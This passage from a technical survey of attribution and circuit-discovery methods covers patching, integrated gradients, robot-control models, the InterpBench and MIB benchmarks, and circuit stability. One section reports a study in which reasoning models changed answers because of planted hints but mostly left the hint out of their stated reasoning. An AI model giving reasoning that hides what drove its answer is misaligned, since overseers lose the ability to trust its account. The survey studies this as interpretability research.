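of the change in the head's output when the passage disappears. With four orders, that is 99.8% for c = 0.2 but 34% for c = 0.9. A passage that dominates a head's attention is thus the hardest to estimate, and it may well be the one that supplied the answer.

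The only language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B and twelve short passages, one of which stated that a coating turns blue when heated. Removing that passage lowered the log-probability of the model's original answer the most. Liaw and colleagues picked out the passage by its large gradient, measured its effect exactly, and estimated the effects of the other eleven using eight sketches per trial. Over 128 trials, these estimates varied less than those from the earlier type of sketch with the same number of calls. The terms did shrink over the four orders examined.

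This test therefore covers the passages that hardly matter, and direct measurement would have taken only twelve removals. The paper describes the experiments as a proof of concept and acknowledges that direct measurement may be faster at this size.

### Images against instructions in robot control

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. If the scene makes the task obvious, the model could succeed without using the instruction. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In each, a vision-language model processes the images and text, and a smaller transformer, the *action expert*, turns random noise into a sequence of movements.

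They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks in LIBERO, a robotics benchmark. The camera images and the robot's state stayed the same, and only the instruction changed, in one of five ways:

- a synonym replaced a verb or noun;
- a more general word replaced it, such as "fruit" for "apple";
- directions were reversed, so that "left" became "right";
- an object absent from the scene replaced the one named;
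- the instruction was left empty.

The model generates actions by predicting how to change a noisy movement into the right one. As their output metric, Wulff and Cangelosi used the squared error of this prediction against the original demonstration. They ran the model on the altered instruction and restored values from the original run, one layer of the action expert at a time. They used attribution patching on the full sample and actual patching on selected layers.

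According to the gradient estimates, reversing directions had the largest effects, mainly in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changes of verb, and GR00T N1.7 to changes of noun. In GR00T N1.7, an empty instruction had the largest effect in the late layers. Reversing directions changed that model's internal states little despite having a large effect on its output, so a small internal change can still affect the action.

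The gradient estimates were accurate for only one of the models:

| Model | Perturbations included | Pearson correlation with actual patching | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | All | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | All | 0.089 (p = 0.49) | 0.097 (p = 0.45) |
| π0.5 | All except reversed directions | 0.097 (p = 0.49) | 0.251 (p = 0.07) |

A correlation of 0.089 with that p-value implies about 60 pairs of measurements. If the pairs were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.33, which is still far from a close match. The worst errors occurred where the gradient predicted the wrong sign. In four layers of π0.5, it predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while actual patching gave effects between −0.05 and −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi report that early layers still mattered most under actual patching, but the gradient does not reliably rank π0.5's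 layers in any finer detail.

The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret, so their sizes are safer evidence. Under the paper's formula, a negative effect means that restoring the original value brought the prediction closer to the demonstration, as we would expect if the layer carries the instruction. Yet the paper suggests self-repair as an explanation for the negative estimates in late layers, and it doesn't explain why so many early estimates are positive.

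The assumption most likely to fail is that the output metric shows whether the model used the instruction properly. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, a robot that follows it moves away from the original demonstration, so its error against that demonstration rises, just as it would if the new instruction had disrupted its movements. The metric can also miss a change in the prediction, since 0.9 and 1.1 have the same squared error when the demonstrated movement is 1.0.

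Wulff and Cangelosi never altered the images, so they can't compare the influence of images and instructions. They cite a study by Grant and colleagues in which restoring only the visual activations recovered almost normal behaviour without an instruction. This suggests the images were sufficient in those tasks, but an instruction could still change the action when present. A direct comparison would use scenes that allow two tasks and vary the image and the instruction separately. The robot would also have to carry out its movements, because each one changes the next image.

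### A planted hint against the model's reasoning

An investigator can add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and compare the model's answers with and without the hint. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the investigator can also check whether the hint appears in that reasoning.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to questions and measured whether a model's answer changed to the hinted option (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). Some hints were innocuous, such as a user's suggestion, while others claimed to reveal an answer obtained without permission. When the answer switched to the hinted option, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so the stated reasoning usually left out an influence that had changed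 the answer.

The assumption most at risk is that an answer which changed between two runs changed because of the hint. Models choose their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed anyway. Suppose a model picks option B on 10 of 100 questions without a hint and on 50 with one. At least 40 of those 50 answers depend on the hint. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint in only 15 of the 50, then at least 25 answers depended on the hint without mentioning it. This calculation doesn't identify which answers those are, and a model can mention a hint but choose B for another reason.

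Even when the written reasoning omits the hint, it may carry the hint's influence, for example by presenting only arguments for option B. An investigator can test this by keeping the reasoning, deleting the hint, recomputing the model's internal values and asking for the answer again. If the model still picks B, the reasoning is enough to produce that answer without the hint. If the model returns to its original choice, the hint was also acting outside the reasoning.

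A model that ignores one kind of hint may follow another. In Shih and colleagues' colour questions, references to evidence, consensus or a credible source all affected how often Qwen followed a false claim, but changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted that rate by only about one percentage point.

### Which cases identify the driver

The hint experiments support claims about what drove the model's answers, at least for groups of answers. The investigator adds or withholds one source, the hint, and the increase in answers that match it is the minimum number that depended on it. The experiments can't determine what drove an answer that the model would have given without the hint.

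Context attribution supports the claim that a passage supplied the answer when removing the passage changes the answer. If removing it has no effect, the passage may still have supplied the answer, because another passage or the model's stored knowledge could replace it. A sketched estimate of the effect needs to be confirmed by actually removing the passage.

When a prompt contradicts a model's stored knowledge and the model repeats the prompt's false statement, we can attribute the answer to the prompt, provided the model would not have given it anyway. It is less certain which internal part determined the answer. The scaling experiments of Yu and colleagues and Ortu and colleagues mainly show what can change the answer, although ablating two heads in GPT-2 also shows that some true answers depended on them. Exchanging natural values gives evidence of a partial contribution, most convincingly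 in Qwen.

The robot study shows only that the predicted movement is sensitive to changes in the instruction. Because the images stayed the same throughout, the results can't show which source drove the action.

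## Comparison of the methods where the right answer is known

Researchers usually test a fast attribution method by comparing it with activation patching, which Zhang and Wang call the gold standard for causal effects and use to judge their second-order corrections. The comparison shows how well a method predicts a patch's result, but not whether the patch identified what drove the output.

For y = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, the gradient is zero for both inputs because y is already at its maximum. Patching either input with zero leaves y at 1, so patching also gives both inputs a score of zero. Integrated gradients, which moves both inputs up from zero together, gives each a score of 0.5. If patching is the standard, the gradient is correct for both inputs and integrated gradients is wrong for both. But setting both inputs to zero lowers y by 1, and only the integrated gradients scores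 add up to that change.

The correct answer also depends on the reference state, so an estimate could match the effects of one set of patches exactly and still not be an answer to the investigator's question.

Other studies compare a method's results with circuits that researchers worked out by hand, such as the one for the two-name task in GPT-2 small. But Wang and colleagues found that circuit by patching, and nobody knows whether it is complete. A more independent test requires a network built to contain a known circuit.

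### Transformers trained to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 such networks. For 85 of them they started from short programs and a tool called Tracr, which turns a program into a transformer that carries it out. Tracr's transformers have a known circuit but are unlike trained ones, since most of their weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new transformer to copy each one:

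1. They assigned every component of the program's circuit to a component in the same layer of the new transformer, which had extra attention heads that were not part of the circuit.
2. They replaced a circuit component's value with its value on another input, in both networks, and trained the new one to give the same output as the original.
3. They replaced the value of a component outside the circuit and penalized the new network if its output was no longer correct.
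4. They also trained the network on ordinary inputs without any replacement.

They added the third step to an existing training method. Without it, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. The last of the 86 networks contains a simplified version of the circuit for the two-name task.

The circuit in these networks is known only relative to a reference state. Suppose a component outside the circuit adds 2 to the output on every input. Replacing its value with the one from another input doesn't change the output, so the training allows this component, but setting its value to zero lowers the output by 2. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern. Under mean ablation only circuit components had an effect, while under zero ablation others did too. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely true but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

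The score is the *AUROC* over connections, the probability that a true connection ranks above a false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. One was ACDC, which patches connections one after another and discards those with little effect. Two were versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. One version selects components and the other selects connections. The remaining two methods were attribution patching for connections, with and without integrated gradients.

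ACDC did significantly better than every method except integrated gradients. An earlier comparison, based largely on hand-found circuits, had not separated ACDC from subnetwork probing, so using known answers changed the result. Gupta and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients is as good as ACDC, but finding no significant difference across 16 networks is weak evidence that the two are equal. Plain attribution patching did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every replacement gave the right output, so part of the poor result may come from how they trained the networks. The networks are also tiny, and each performs only one task.

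### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses one network of this kind and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the two-name task, two-digit arithmetic, school science questions, and multiple-choice questions about colours.

Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so the benchmark scores a proposed circuit by how well it works alone. The investigator replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a contrasting input and measures the *faithfulness*,

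f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the difference between two answers' logits and the empty circuit has every component replaced. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and summarize the results in two scores. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, so higher is better. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so zero is best.

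CPR and CMD reward different circuits. Suppose one component adds 3 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1, so the full model gives 2. A circuit with only the first component has a faithfulness of 1.5. This raises its CPR, but it counts against the circuit under CMD because it is 0.5 away from the full model's faithfulness of 1. CPR is useful for finding what supports an answer, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what works against the answer.

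This table gives the AUROC on the network with a known circuit and the CMD on the two-name task in three ordinary models. All the methods except the random control and information flow routes use values from the contrasting input.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
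| Attribution patching, connections | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, connections | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients over activations, connections | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, components | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
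| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

Most surprisingly, exact patching, the usual standard for judging the gradient methods, ranks the known connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for its uneven results. They could only run it on fewer examples, and measuring each connection separately may not predict the effect of removing many together. But too few examples would tend to push the AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, about the same as the gradient methods. A systematic cause therefore seems more likely to me than noise, perhaps in how the ranking treats negative effects, but we can't tell from only one network.

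The two kinds of score also disagree elsewhere. Information flow routes, an intervention-free method that measures similarity between what one component writes and what the next one reads, scores 0.71 on the known circuit but is worse than random on Llama. Attribution patching with average values instead of contrasting inputs has a slightly higher AUROC than the version in the table (0.78), but a much worse distance on GPT-2 small (0.29). Mueller and colleagues expected the second result because the distance is computed with contrasting inputs. Faithfulness scores are therefore still partly circular. They improve on single patches in one respect, because they replace everything outside the circuit at once, so a circuit that leaves out two components that can substitute for each other will fail.

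*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight more methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask. The averaged scores reached a CPR of 2.43 on the two-name task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples. Its circuits were very close to the full model on most tasks, but on the colour questions in Llama their distance from it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. A third method, which scores whole paths from input to output, did well on GPT-2 small (a distance of 0.02) and badly on Qwen (0.57).

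Small differences in these results are unreliable. Arad and colleagues describe all the scores as coming from a private test set, but their baseline figures match those Mueller and colleagues give for the public set. Exact patching had a CPR of 2.39 on the private set, and using that figure removes most of the winning method's lead over it. None of the new methods has a score on the network with the known circuit.

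The benchmark's second track tests whether part of an internal state represents a particular intermediate result, such as the carried digit in an addition. Directions trained with distributed alignment search did best overall. For the carried digit in Gemma-2 2B, however, they had the expected effect in only 31% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 29% for copying the whole state. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no variable for the carried digit, so a low score could mean either that the method failed or that the hypothesis was wrong.

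### Connections and single components

Attribution patching ranks connections well in these tests but ranks single components badly. One reason is that the gradient estimate for a component is the sum of the estimates for its outgoing connections, so positive and negative estimates can cancel. If a component has two outgoing connections with estimates of +5 and −4.8, both rank near the top of a list of connections, but the component scores only 0.2.

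The benchmark also measures circuit size in connections, and including a component counts as including all its outgoing ones. Suppose a component has 100 outgoing connections and only two matter. A circuit limited to 50 connections has room for those two but not for the whole component. (Mueller and colleagues soften this by scoring each dimension of a component's output separately and counting it as a fraction of the connections, but the unneeded ones still take up space.)

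That accounting can't explain the AUROC of 0.30, which doesn't depend on circuit size. Integrated gradients raises it to 0.62, so curvature probably causes some of the error. Component methods can also outperform connection methods. On the colour questions in Llama, integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.87 for components and 1.05 for connections.

### Relevance patching and GIM

RelP (relevance patching) is one of two other methods that change the gradient. Arora and colleagues used it to make attribution scores sum to the output. Zhang and Wang credit it with more faithful circuits, although it didn't improve the selection of whole heads and MLP layers.

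The other, GIM, deals with the softmax in attention, where lowering the attention on one position raises it on others. Suppose two positions hold the same clue, each with a value of 1, and a head gives half its attention to each. Changing either position's attention score alone only moves weight between the two, so the head's output stays at 1. The exact effect of the change is therefore zero, and so is the gradient for either score.

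A method that credited both positions would disagree with single patches, and that credit would count as an error in a test against activation patching. This could partly explain why GIM made the estimates for the most important heads less accurate. Zhang and Wang distinguish methods that aim to estimate patching effects from those that aim at interactions or faithful circuits. A network with a known circuit would be a fairer test, but neither RelP nor GIM appears in the result tables of the benchmark's paper or the shared task.

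### How much the results vary

A method that finds the right circuit should find much the same one when the examples change slightly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for attribution patching and integrated gradients on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used the two-name task, subject–verb agreement and choosing a later year.

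Some of the variation occurs even when effects are measured exactly. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection typically varied between inputs by about half its average size, while the estimates from attribution patching often varied by more than their average. Small differences in score can then determine whether a connection is included in the selected circuit.

Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

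| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum overlap of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, for calling a circuit stable. They take the higher figures for new and paraphrased examples as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust. But they didn't paraphrase the agreement task, so the rows cover different tasks and aren't directly comparable.

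Changing the settings had larger effects. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one run of integrated gradients used average values as the reference and summed the scores, while another used patched values and median scores. The circuits had 28 and 10 connections and an overlap of 0.086, or three shared connections. The difference in size accounts for some of the low overlap, which would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Still, the circuit errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20.

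Stability doesn't guarantee a good circuit. On the agreement task, the overlaps with the most typical circuit were all above 0.5, yet every circuit disagreed with the model on about three quarters of the inputs. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the input vectors of GPT-2 small, the selected connections changed with the amount of noise. They note that their overlap measure treats all connections alike, so a core set of connections could stay the same while the others change.

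In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) trace part of the variation to how integrated gradients weights the slopes. The common version weights the slope at every step equally, although a component may change much more in some steps than in others. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the component's change in that step.

For example, let the input x go from 0 to 1 and let y = a² + 0.8b, with a = x² and b = x. The part of y that comes from a rises by 1, and the part from b rises by 0.8. Integrated gradients assigns only 2/3 to a, because it averages the slope 2a evenly over x, so it ranks b above a. CEAP assigns 1 to a and 0.8 to b. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such separate branches in the same order as patching does, but the proof covers only branches whose effects add up, and it again uses patching as the standard. In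 their experiments, the circuits CEAP found from different samples of the same task overlapped with each other at least as much as those found by integrated gradients.

CEAP doesn't remove the variation between wordings. In GPT-2 small, the sentence patterns for the agreement task fell into two groups. Circuits for single prompts overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole data sets and left out this task, so the high overlap for paraphrases in the table above doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. If half the prompts use one head and half use another, an average over all of them can be stable without describing either half.

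Wu and colleagues also warn that the faithfulness ratio can mislead when the full model's output barely changes. If switching to the contrasting input changes the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the circuit is off by 400%, although the two changes differ by only 0.04. They argue that most extreme scores on single prompts arise this way and don't indicate a bad circuit.

### Two subcircuits with the same behaviour

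When two different circuits reproduce the model equally well, an investigator can try to choose between them with interventions. Suppose that a network takes an input x between 0 and 1, copies it to an early value s, and then copies s to two later values, u and v. The output is

y = min(1, u + 5 × max(0, v − 1))

Subcircuit A keeps only the route through u, so its output is min(1, u). Subcircuit B is a rival explanation in which the answer comes through v, with output min(1, v). On every input, both give exactly the same output as the full network. These are the results of intervening when x = 0.5:

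| Intervention | Full network | Subcircuit A | Subcircuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set s to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set u to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Set v to 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Set v to 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Setting s to 3 can't separate the candidates, because it pushes all the outputs to their maximum. The two interventions within the normal range favour A. The last intervention favours B because it opens a route that stays closed as long as v is at most 1, but B is wrong about how the network handles real inputs.

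Interventions can therefore distinguish between subcircuits A and B when no amount of input-output data could, but the investigator must first decide which range of values the explanation has to cover, and no intervention can settle that choice. If the explanation has to cover only values that occur on real inputs, A is correct. If it also has to predict what happens after an error or a deliberate edit pushes v above 1, neither subcircuit is enough, because A leaves out v and B leaves out u.

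### The methods side by side

Path patching, Shapley values, regression on removals and modular response analysis have no scores in these benchmarks. The closest check for Shapley values is the arcade network, where researchers could trace the mechanism behind the values. For modular response analysis, it is the recovery of a known protein chain in rat cells.

In this table, n is the number of influences, Z the number of steps in integrated gradients (often 5 or 10) and K the number of random orders. The run counts are for a single input and leave out the one or two unperturbed runs that most of the methods need.

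| Method | What it measures | What it assumes | Cost in model runs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a very small change, per unit | The slope also holds for larger changes | One forward and one backward pass | Gives a saturated influence a score near zero |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope between a reference and the present input, times the change | The reference and the path suit the question | Z forward and backward passes, or nZ for a separate path per influence | Divides interactions by a rule that depends on the path |
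| Ablation | Total response to removing one influence | The replacement removes information without adding any | n | Misses substitutes, and counts damage from unnatural values |
| Activation patching | Total response to the difference between two inputs | The inputs differ only in what is under study | n | Misses substitutes and anything both inputs share |
| Path patching | Response through one chosen route | The values held fixed form a natural state with the patched one | Two per route, so up to about n² for all pairs | Leaves out interactions between routes |
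| Shapley values | Average effect of adding an influence to groups of others | An equal split of interactions is wanted | nK, or 2ⁿ for an exact result | Gives the same score to substitutes and to influences that need each other |
| Regression on removals | Weight of each influence in a linear prediction of the output | Effects nearly add up at the chosen removal rate | Usually several times n, fewer if most weights are zero | Scores change with the removal rate |
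| Modular response analysis | Direct strength of each influence | Settled, nearly linear responses, all influences measured, and no perturbation that reaches the output directly | n, recording every influence each time | Large errors when perturbations have similar effects, and wrong strengths when an influence is missing |
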